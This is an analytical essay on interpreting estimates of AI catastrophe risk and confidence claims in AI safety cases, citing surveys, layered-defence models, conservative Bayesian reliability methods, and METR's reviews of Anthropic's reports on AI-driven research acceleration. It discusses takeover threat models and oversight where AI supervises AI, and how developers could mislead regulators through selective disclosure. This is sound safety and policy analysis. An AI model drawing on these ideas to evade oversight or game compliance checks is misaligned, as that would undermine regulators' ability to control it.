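The spread also depends heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median of about 50% on a similar question. These people had chosen to attend, they answered more than two years after the researchers, and the question was worded slightly differently, so the result doesn't show that the researchers were wrong. But anyone who took the researchers' 5% as the informed public's view would have underestimated this audience's median by a factor of ten.

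A single answer may also leave out much of what the respondent thinks, as the dementia survey showed. The spread of single answers shows how much researchers disagree, but not how unsure each one is.

A narrow spread of estimates is no more reliable as a bound than a wide one. Kauk asked 241 language models the researchers' question. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The estimates are probably similar because the models were trained on similar texts, including published surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on AI risk that doesn't exist among people.

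Each model also gave an interval that it was 90% confident contained the probability. Such an interval isn't an outer set, because it leaves out values to which the model assigns the other 10%. The intervals' upper limits were 2.7 percentage points higher at the maximum setting for reasoning length than at the medium setting, although the models' best estimates hardly changed.

Experts could all make the same mistake, so even a complete set of everyone's opinions would not put an upper limit on the risk of AI catastrophe. Setting that limit requires evidence about AI systems and the safeguards around them.

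### Layers of defence and unknown ways to survive

Some estimates start from a model of how catastrophe could happen. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four layers of protection, and humanity survives if any of them holds:

1. Technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying humanity.
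4. People can reliably detect and disable AI systems that have destructive goals.

The probability of catastrophe is the chance that the first layer fails, multiplied by the chance that each later layer fails given that the earlier ones have. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of failing, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that even someone with no information should give a higher figure. Some methods of oversight use AI to supervise AI, which works only if the supervising AI has safe goals. If those methods make up half of oversight, oversight has only a 25% chance of working after the third layer has failed, and the risk rises to 0.5³ × 0.75, or about 9.4%. If a third of oversight depends on safe AI, a third on a research ban and a third on neither, only the last third can still help. Oversight then fails with probability 5/6, and the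 risk is about 10.4%. These figures depend on giving equal probabilities to possibilities that one has no evidence to choose between, a principle that Grossi admits is controversial. They are also single numbers, even though the estimator has no evidence. Treating the dependence between layers as unknown would give bounds instead.

Grossi identifies two kinds of uncertainty that the model leaves out. **State-space uncertainty** is about whether the list of possibilities is complete, since there may be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. One could add a fifth layer for them, but nothing determines its probability of failing. If that probability is 50%, the risk falls from 6.25% to 3.125%. If the layer instead contains four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that neither a number nor a range is likely to be justified.

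A wide range may still be possible. If the unknown layer can fail with any probability from 0 to 1, and the other four figures are right, the risk lies between 0 and 6.25%, since extra ways to survive can only lower it. But Grossi points out that unknown factors might also change the chances of the four known layers. The upper limit therefore depends on the assumption that they don't. An estimator who reports 0 to 6.25% should state this assumption, because even an exhaustive account of their beliefs wouldn't make it true.

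**Option uncertainty** is uncertainty about what an action will lead to. If governments try and fail to ban research on powerful AI, safety research may lose its funding in the meantime, leaving people less able to control the AI that eventually appears. Grossi compares this to nuclear power, where accidents discouraged research that might have produced safer reactors.

In the layered model, the risk without an attempted ban is 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5%, where 0.25 is the chance that the last two layers both fail. An attempt with a 50% chance of success raises the risk only if its failure would more than double that 0.25. If the chance of success is only 10%, the attempt raises the risk if its failure would increase the 0.25 to more than 0.25/0.9, or about 0.28. A policymaker can't tell from an estimate of the overall risk, even an exhaustive one, whether attempting a ban would lower it.

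### Whether policymakers should use the estimates

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should not rely on any of these numbers. Their argument is roughly:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to them.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability by comparison with past events, by a reliable theory, or by a record of successful predictions.
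3. For AI extinction, no past event is similar enough, no theory is good enough, and no record of predictions is relevant.
4. So governments should not base policy on such probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how energy relates to frequency, so they can estimate the risk of a huge impact that nobody has seen. AI risk depends on future technology and politics, for which there is no such model. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the superforecasters' from nearly zero to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly the same speculation that anyone might offer. This is some evidence that the forecasters did not have better reasons that they left out.

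They also argue that scoring can't reveal who overestimates rare risks. Suppose two forecasters always know the correct probability and report it, except that one never goes below 1%. If they forecast different events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, reliably identifying the better forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and about a trillion with a quadratic score.

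These numbers are so large mainly because the forecasters were given different events. If both forecast the same events, only those with probabilities below 1% help distinguish them. Going by the second forecaster's reports, 10 of every 1,000 such events should happen, but on average only about 5 will, which is usually enough to tell the forecasters apart. This weakens the claim that nobody can detect such a bias, but we don't have a thousand events resembling AI extinction to test it on.

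Most importantly for interpreting a single number, they argue that a forecaster with a range has reason to report its upper end. Under the quadratic penalty described earlier, a forecaster who reports q when the probability is p has an expected penalty of q² + p(1 − 2q). For any q below one half, this is highest when p is highest. A forecaster whose range is 0.1% to 2% and who wants the lowest worst-case penalty should therefore report 2%. A policymaker who treats this as a best guess will overestimate how high the forecaster believes the risk is.

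*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 restatement, adds that forecasting is generally valuable and that forecasters don't intend to mislead. Narayanan even advises the expert panel behind the 2026 survey. The restatement's advice is for the people who receive these probabilities, especially policymakers.

Some replies defend the estimates themselves. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey of AI researchers says that three versions of the extinction question all had medians of 5% or 10%, so the result doesn't depend on a single wording. The researchers could still be wrong, since they could share a bias. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that an AI model matched superforecasters on the Institute's benchmark in July 2026, which gives some reason to take AI forecasts seriously. But a benchmark can only score questions with known answers, so premise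 3 still holds for extinction.

Many policies don't require an exact probability of catastrophe. A reader of *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a post about the disagreement among researchers, commented that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. Some of the skeptics in the 2023 study also considered a 1% risk high. If a measure is worthwhile at every probability a reasonable person could hold, a government can justify it without defending any one of them. This works for measures that impose little burden, such as incident reporting, but less well for a ban on open models, which would burden some people heavily and might be justified only at the higher probabilities.

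Another objection is that doing nothing also relies on an estimate of the risk, namely that it is low enough to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a principle about government, and better estimates wouldn't settle it.

### Reporting what an estimate leaves out

Lohn recommends that policymakers continue to ask for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers give C and N, and the rest is ignorance. The public can also learn something from the answers about the reasons for an estimate, which Narayanan and Kapoor find missing. Lohn concedes that the new figures may be no more accurate than probabilities, partly because analysts have had less practice with them.

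Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, describes a similar problem in conversations about AI. Some people report the probability their own model of the future implies, while others first adjust for "Knightian" uncertainty, meaning flaws or gaps in the model that they can't identify. An unadjusted "90%" sounds absurdly overconfident to a listener who expects the adjustment.

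Ngo thinks the best numerical format would be "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty", which closely resembles Lohn's triplet. People often add Z to the "false" side because they think the other side has the burden of proof. Suppose someone's model implies a 90% chance of catastrophe and they give the model a 70% chance of being sound. The triplet is [0.63, 0.07, 0.3], so the probability could be anything from 0.63 to 0.93. If they add the 0.3 to the "false" side and report "63% true, 37% false", the listener can't tell that most of the 37% is ignorance.

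Ngo advises people to describe their model where possible, for example by saying "I see very few plausible ways for us to survive", and to label any number as coming from that model alone. The listener then knows that the number is partial and can ask for the missing adjustment.

Reports should also state which question people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first presented some answers as plain probabilities, although the question was about what other panellists would say. The institute corrected this after readers pointed it out. Panellists' own beliefs may differ from what they expect others to say, so neither reading of the original figures would have given those beliefs.

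### What a policymaker may infer from a range

Suppose an expert tells a minister that the probability p of an AI catastrophe this century is between 1% and 10%. A proposed safety rule would cost 1 and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost 100 (these numbers are invented). The rule would save 50p on average, so it is worth its cost if p is above 2%.

| What the range represents | Is the risk at least 1%? | Is it above 2%? | What the minister can do |
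|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the expert believes | The expert says yes | The expert has no opinion | Choose a decision rule and defend it publicly |
| Limits the expert accepts | The expert says yes | The expert may have an opinion | Ask the expert |
| The lowest and highest answers in a survey | Everyone who answered says yes | Opinions may differ | Compare the reasons for low and high answers |

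If the rule cost only 0.4, it would be worthwhile whenever p was above 0.8%. The expert's whole range would then support it on either reading. The survey's range would show only that the rule is worthwhile by the respondents' estimates, since someone outside the sample might put the risk at 0.1%.

Under either reading, the minister should ask what the expert assumes about government action. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some forecasters in the 2026 survey doubted that a catastrophe would kill 10% of the population because they expected earlier disasters to prompt protective rules. A low estimate made for that reason is not an argument against such rules, because it depends on governments adopting them. To decide on the safety rule, the minister needs one range for the risk with the rule and another for the risk without it.

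## Safety cases under each reading

A regulator deciding about a single AI system can ask the developer for a safety case, which uses tests and reasoning about that system to argue that it is safe enough. The case ends in a claim such as "deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Nobody can be certain that such a claim is true, so the developer has to state how confident it is in it. That statement can be exhaustive or partial, like any other estimate.

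### Confidence in a cyber-misuse argument

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to measure confidence in a safety case about cyber misuse, starting from an existing template for an "inability" argument. Such an argument claims a system is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm. The template splits the main claim into the claims that the system would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

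They applied Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The assessor first checks that the smaller claims would establish the main claim if they were all true. The assessor then gives each basic component of the argument a probability and combines these into an overall figure. Meanwhile, other people look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim or a step.

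The overall figure measures confidence in the argument, not the probability of harm. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun and such predictions have been wrong one time in 20, we can be 95% confident in the forecast. A safety argument can fail even when the system is safe, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. With 95% confidence in the argument, the probability that the safety claim is true could be anything from 0.95 to 1. The remaining 0.05 is closer to what Lohn calls ignorance than to evidence of danger.

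Barrett and colleagues estimated the components' probabilities with a variation of the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates and revise them after seeing the group's answers. Language models played all the experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce than those of human experts, and possibly more transparent. They could still be wrong, since models trained on similar texts may share the same mistakes.

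They combined the probabilities for a small fragment of the case, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. Two methods give almost the same answer:

- product: 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952
- sum of doubts: 1 − 7 × 0.007 = 0.951

Unlike the sum of doubts, the product assumes that the components are independent. The sum of doubts gives the lower bound that natural extension yields when nothing is known about how the components are related. The upper bound is 0.993, which applies if a single flaw would make all seven components fail. The product and the sum of doubts are close here only because the doubts are small. With 95% confidence in each component, the product is 0.70, the sum of doubts gives 0.65, and the upper bound is 0.95.

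A complete safety case has many more than seven components, so each must meet a stricter requirement. With 50 components, the sum of doubts allows only 0.1% doubt about each. Barrett and colleagues suspect that such confidence would be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about future events. They note that several different arguments for the same claim might help. But as with the filter and the monitor, the benefit depends on whether the arguments share a weakness, such as reliance on the same test results.

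Barrett and colleagues use an adversarial search for defeaters, in which challengers, including some from outside the company, look for flaws because developers have blind spots about their own systems. The developer then prioritizes these doubts by how likely each one is to be right, how much it would reduce confidence, whether it would break the logic of the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve. Resolving a doubt may mean changing the argument or the system itself. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but thought that trying to do so produced better safety cases.

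### Criticism from safety engineers

Engineers from older industries object to how AI developers build these arguments. Feakins and colleagues criticise the same cyber template because it supports the claim about new kinds of attack with evidence alone, without an argument for why the evidence establishes the claim. A probability for that claim therefore covers an unstated step, which makes it difficult to look for defeaters of that step.

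They mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and crash-free tests are only part of the evidence for this. But they think AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. A fuller case would cover training decisions, such as measures to limit a model's knowledge of chemical or biological weapons, and would continue until the developer retires the model.

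Feakins and colleagues warn that without this work, safety cases can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise for approving a decision somebody has already made. They point out that AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing the success of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation. That justification fails if researchers adopt the name but not the methods.

A developer that reports 95% confidence may have stated everything it believes about the argument it wrote, even though the argument omits most of the system's history. The exhaustive reading would then be correct, but the figure would still be a poor basis for a regulator's approval.

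### The worst case behind 99% confidence

A developer can make a strong safety claim with less confidence or a weaker one with more confidence. For example, it could claim that its system poses no cyber risk, or only that the probability of a very costly attack is below some limit. To compare such claims, a regulator needs a way to combine the limit with the confidence in it.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how British nuclear regulators faced this problem with the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. The reactor's protection software was originally supposed to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it had to act. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, and the regulators accepted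 the system on that basis. Some of the reasoning seemed to be that fair confidence in the stricter figure made it safe to treat the looser one as certain.

Bishop and colleagues asked when such reasoning is valid. Their approach became known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states a few beliefs about the system, and the method finds the worst result under any probability distribution consistent with those beliefs.

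Let F be the system's unknown failure probability, the share of demands on which it would fail in the long run. The assessor is uncertain about F in the way that someone may be uncertain about a coin's bias. Suppose the assessor's only stated belief is that F is at most y, with confidence 1 − x, so that x is the doubt. The assessor's own probability that the next demand fails is the average value of F, weighted by how likely each value is. The worst case follows in three steps:

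1. With probability 1 − x, F is at most y. The average is highest if F equals y in this case, which contributes (1 − x)y.
2. With probability x, F is above y. The average is highest if F equals 1 in this case, which contributes x.
3. The highest possible average is therefore (1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

If a developer is 99% confident that F is at most 0.001, then x is 0.01 and y is 0.001, so the worst case is 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001 = 0.01099. A regulator with a threshold of 0.01 would have to reject the system, even though the developer is 99% confident that F is at most a tenth of that threshold.

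Nearly all of this figure comes from the doubt, because the worst case assumes the system always fails if the claim is wrong. A stricter claim barely lowers the figure unless the doubt also shrinks. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an assessor who wants a worst case of 0.001 and claims F is below 0.0001 needs 99.91% confidence in that claim. They consider the method too conservative to be useful when it relies on prior beliefs alone.

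The result changes if the assessor also thinks that F is at most 0.1 even when the original claim is wrong. The second contribution then falls from 0.01 to 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the worst case becomes 0.00099 + 0.001, or about 0.002, which is well below the threshold. Any upper limit below 0.9 on F when the claim is wrong would be enough to pass.

### What the first figure means

On the exhaustive reading, an assessor who reports only 99% confidence in the limit of 0.001 has no opinion about how often the system would fail if the limit were wrong, so 0.011 is their real upper probability of failure on the next demand. Their lower probability is about 0.00001, because F could be 0 if the limit is right and barely above 0.001 if it is wrong. This range includes the threshold of 0.01, and only new evidence or new thinking can narrow it.

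On the partial reading, 0.011 is a correct upper bound that may be far too high. The regulator shouldn't conclude that the assessor considers a failure probability of 1 plausible. The regulator can ask the assessor how badly the system might perform if the claim were wrong, and the answer may bring the worst case below the threshold without more testing.

Bishop and colleagues describe an expert who is "only willing – or able" to state one point of a belief distribution. The report is partial if the expert could say more but is unwilling to, and exhaustive if the expert has no further belief to report. The formula gives the same bound in both cases. Bishop and colleagues also expect that a real expert, if asked, would often add something about the values below y, which favours the partial reading.

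The gap between the bound and the assessor's actual belief can be large. In another of their examples, a system passes 4,602 tests in a row. An assessor who initially considered every value of F from 0 to 1 equally likely would then have 99% confidence that F is below 0.001. The assessor's complete distribution after the tests has a mean of 1/4,604, or about 0.0002. If the assessor reports only the 99% confidence, a regulator applying the formula gets a figure about 50 times that mean.

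*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that its method is meant to avoid the difficult task of finding a distribution that captures "all, and only all" of an assessor's beliefs. That phrase closely matches the definition of an exhaustive report, which the method does not need.

### Adding tests and further beliefs

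Successful tests make the worst case much less severe. Bishop and colleagues calculated the worst case for an assessor who starts with 99% confidence that F is at most 0.0005. They then considered assessors who also give some probability to the system having no faults and never failing.

| Tests without failure | No belief about perfection | 10% probability of no faults | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
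| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0104 | 0.0102 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.00085 | 0.00080 | 0.00060 | 0.00040 |
| 100 | 0.00054 | 0.00048 | 0.00028 | 0.00008 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00042 | 0.00019 | 0.00003 |

The first few tests help most, because a system that always fails would have failed at once. If the assessor has no belief that the system may be perfect, the figure never falls below 0.0005 however many tests it passes, since the worst case puts all the assessor's confidence exactly at that limit. With such a belief, the figure can keep falling below 0.0005. After 1,000 tests, an assessor with a 90% belief in perfection gets a figure about 16 times lower than an assessor with none, although both began with 99% confidence.

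*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports that the worst-case answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as assessors fill in more of their beliefs. This gives developers an incentive to complete a partial report, but also to invent favourable beliefs, so a regulator should ask for the reasons behind each one. For example, a belief that the software is perfect may be reasonable for a small protection program that engineers have formally verified, but it is hard to see what could support that belief for a large language model.

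The tests must also resemble real use, and the testers must recognise every failure. Neither condition is easy to meet for AI misuse, because attackers search for the unusual requests that make safeguards fail. A thousand ordinary requests without a failure provide little evidence that the safeguards would withstand an attacker's best attempt. The results may also depend on each other, for instance if the tests are variations on one attack. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the worst-case approach to this problem.

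An assessor also cannot find the worst distribution once and reuse it for every question. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, doing so leads to optimistic errors. In the table's example, the worst distribution before testing puts a probability of 0.01 on a system that always fails. A single success rules out such a system, so updating this distribution gives 0.0005. The correct worst case after one success is about 0.003, six times as high, and comes from a different distribution. The regulator should therefore keep the stated beliefs and search for the worst case again whenever the question or the evidence changes.

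### Proofs that depend on a world model

Some researchers hope to replace confidence in test results with mathematical proof. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach to "guaranteed safe" AI with three components: a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect the world; a specification, which states which outcomes are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, set out to develop this approach.

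The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm, but only for the world that the model describes. Suppose a developer proves that the risk is at most one in a million within the model, and an assessor is 99% confident that the model is adequate for the real world. If no one has set a limit on the risk when the model is wrong, the formula for conservative claims gives a worst case of 0.01 + 0.000001 − 0.00000001, which is almost exactly 0.01. Lowering the proven limit to one in a billion would barely change this result.

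A world model can represent uncertainty with a set of distributions. If the set contains the distribution that describes the real world, a bound that holds for every member also holds in the real world. The bound may not hold there if the set contains only a few scenarios that the modellers found easy to describe. The developer's report should therefore state the proved bound and the confidence in the model separately. A regulator who sees only "one in a million" can't tell whether anyone has considered how confident to be in the model.

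### Omitted beliefs and omitted defeaters

An upper bound that the developer accepts remains valid if the developer has left out other beliefs, since further constraints can only shrink the credal set. Arguments from evidence are different, because an additional fact can defeat them. Suppose a regulator initially gives a 10% probability that a new system can carry out dangerous cyberattacks. The developer reports that the system failed every test of this ability. The tests would miss a dangerous system 5% of the time, and a harmless system always fails them. The probability that the system is dangerous falls to:

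0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.6%

The developer first estimates a probability of about 0.55% that the system is dangerous, which is below a threshold of 1%. Then the regulator learns that the testers didn't give the system the tools that attackers would use, so the tests would miss a dangerous system 80% of the time. The probability becomes 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9), or about 8.2%. The first estimate was too low by a factor of about 15, even though every statement supporting it in the developer's report could have been true.

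If the developer knew about the missing tools, 0.6% was never its full estimate. It was not a partial report as defined earlier either, because the developer's belief set does not lie inside the reported one. If the developer didn't know, 0.6% may have described its beliefs exhaustively, but those beliefs were based on a false assumption about the tests. Regulators should therefore ask whether a bound accounts for everything the developer knows or only the evidence listed in the safety case.

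A list of defeaters also needs more care than a list of constraints. If a developer lists ten doubts and resolves them all, an eleventh could still overturn the argument. On the exhaustive reading, the developer knows of no other doubts, which is useful but doesn't show that none exist. On the partial reading, the developer may know of others, and a regulator who approves the system based on the list is taking an unnecessary risk.

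### Selective disclosure of test results

Developers can also mislead by choosing which results to publish. Suppose again that a system has a 10% probability of being dangerous. A safe system passes every safety test, while a dangerous one passes each test half the time, independently of the others. The developer publishes one passing result.

| What the developer did | Probability that the system is dangerous |
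|---|---|
| Ran one test and published the pass | 5.3% |
| Ran five tests and would have published any single pass | 9.7% |
| Ran five tests and passed all of them | 0.3% |

In the second case the published result is nearly worthless, because a dangerous system has a 97% chance of passing at least one of five tests. The regulator could solve this by agreeing on the tests in advance and treating each missing result as a failure. A developer with good results would then have a strong reason to publish them.

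That rule is too harsh when a developer has legitimate reasons for secrecy. A test result might reveal how to carry out an attack or build a more capable model. An honest developer and one hiding bad results may then publish similar reports, and the regulator can't tell them apart without help from someone who has seen the unpublished evidence.

Missing information can also distort a report when nobody intends to hide it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a February 2026 risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and objected that the company had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer. METR has since updated the review. Counting a missing response as a "no" goes further than even the exhaustive reading, under which a silent respondent has no opinion.

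### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR later had to publish a partial report of its own. It spent about 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

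In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), the blogger thezvi reproduces METR's main conclusions. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR also thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

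The figures 1.3 and 3 are values that METR takes seriously, not limits it accepts, so a reader can't conclude that the acceleration is at most threefold. The published estimate is also less detailed than what METR believes. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the redactions limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates. Readers therefore know that the report is partial and roughly what kind of belief is missing. They also have to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal, as METR itself concedes according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

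The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a doubling and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold. Cotra also quotes an early November securities filing in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

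Anthropic's August report shows how a public statement can differ from the belief behind it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

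If readers take the public sentence as an upper limit, it excludes values that Anthropic considered plausible, so it is not an outer set for the private belief. The partial reading would not prevent this mistake. Anthropic may have meant the sentence only as a best guess, in which case it should have said so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models available in July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

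Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious reason not to publish the evidence, but it applies less to sharing it with a regulator who can keep it confidential.

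A report without redactions can also be partial. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions. However, they had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they could not reveal evidence that the report left out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions to comment on in the February report, but that report relied substantially on non-public evidence. A regulator should ask what the reviewers could see as well as what the company removed from their review.

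### Who has to prove what

A regulator can require the developer to show that the risk is below a threshold, or can take on the burden of showing that it is above. If the reported range is 0.1% to 2% and the threshold is 1%, neither side can prove its case from the report. The system therefore stays off the market if the developer has the burden of proof, and enters it if the regulator does.

The choice of rule also affects how much developers report. If the regulator has to prove that the risk is above 1%, a developer benefits from reporting a vague estimate with a low lower bound. Putting the burden of proof on the developer removes this advantage. Like the worst-case rule, it also gives developers a reason to state favourable beliefs they would otherwise leave out. But it may block a safe system whose developer can't afford to gather enough evidence.

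Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study how to shift the burden while keeping compliant companies in the market. In their scheme, a company pays a fee to enter and chooses from a menu of licences. Each licence sets how much the company may earn based on how its system performs in tests. The regulator designs the menu so that a non-compliant company can't expect to recover the fee under any licence, while a compliant company can expect a profit under at least one.

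For example, suppose a system is compliant if it fails fewer than 2% of requests. A company pays 1 to enter, and its licence lets it earn 7.5 if the system passes 100 random tests in a row, and nothing otherwise. A system that fails 2% of requests passes all the tests with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.133, so its expected earnings are just under the entry fee. A system that fails only 0.1% of requests can expect to earn about 6.8. If companies know their own failure rates, the non-compliant ones stay out, and the regulator can infer from a company's entry an opinion that the company might have left out of a report.

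If a company has an indeterminate belief about the failure rate, ranging from 0.1% to 3%, its expected earnings range from about 6.8 down to 0.36. Whether it enters then depends on its decision rule as well as its beliefs. These incentives also depend on the company caring about expected profit, and no licence fee can compensate for a catastrophe.

Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can build a scheme of this kind if and only if the results that count as non-compliant form a credal set, in the strict sense of a closed, convex set of distributions. Convexity means that any random mixture of two non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. Some sensible rules don't meet this condition. Suppose a system is non-compliant if its error rate is 20% or more for either of two groups of users:

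| System | Errors for group 1 | Errors for group 2 | Compliant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0% | No |
| B | 0% | 30% | No |
| A or B at random for each request | 15% | 15% | Yes |

A company could pass by switching randomly between two bad systems without improving either. If the regulator closes this loophole by banning all such mixtures, it also excludes a company with a single system that has 15% errors for both groups, because the test results look the same. The same problem can arise with any checklist on which a system fails if it misses one item.

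The credal set in this theorem is the regulator's definition of non-compliance, not a description of anyone's uncertain beliefs. Companies will treat everything outside the set as allowed, so the regulator can't just publish a few examples of forbidden behaviour. The set has to be exhaustive even if the beliefs behind it are not.

### What to declare and what to conclude

Developers could prevent most of these misunderstandings by adding a short declaration to the safety case. They should state whether each range or confidence level fully describes their belief or is only a limit they accept, and whether it takes account of all their evidence. If they have 99% confidence in a claim, they should also say what they expect if it is wrong, or that they have no opinion. The declaration should list every relevant test they ran and every unresolved defeater they know of. If some of this has to stay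 secret, an independent reviewer who can see it should state whether the conclusion depends on it.

The regulator's conclusions then depend on what the developer declared. The table assumes a threshold of 0.01 for the probability of failure.

| What the developer submits | If it is exhaustive | If it is partial |
|---|---|---|
| An upper limit of 0.008 that takes account of all its evidence | The developer's estimate meets the threshold | The same |
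| 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.001 | The upper probability is 0.011, so the developer needs new evidence | The upper probability is at most 0.011, so ask what happens if the claim is wrong |
| A list of resolved defeaters | The developer knows of no others, but outsiders should still look | The developer may know of others, so approval should wait |
| A conclusion with redacted evidence | The conclusion states the whole belief, but the regulator can't check its basis | The regulator needs the missing beliefs as well as the evidence |

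If the developer doesn't say which reading is correct, the regulator can safely use the partial reading for limits the developer has accepted. For defeaters and test results, the regulator should assume that some may be missing until the developer confirms in writing that the list is complete. A false confirmation would at least give the regulator a clear reason to withdraw approval.
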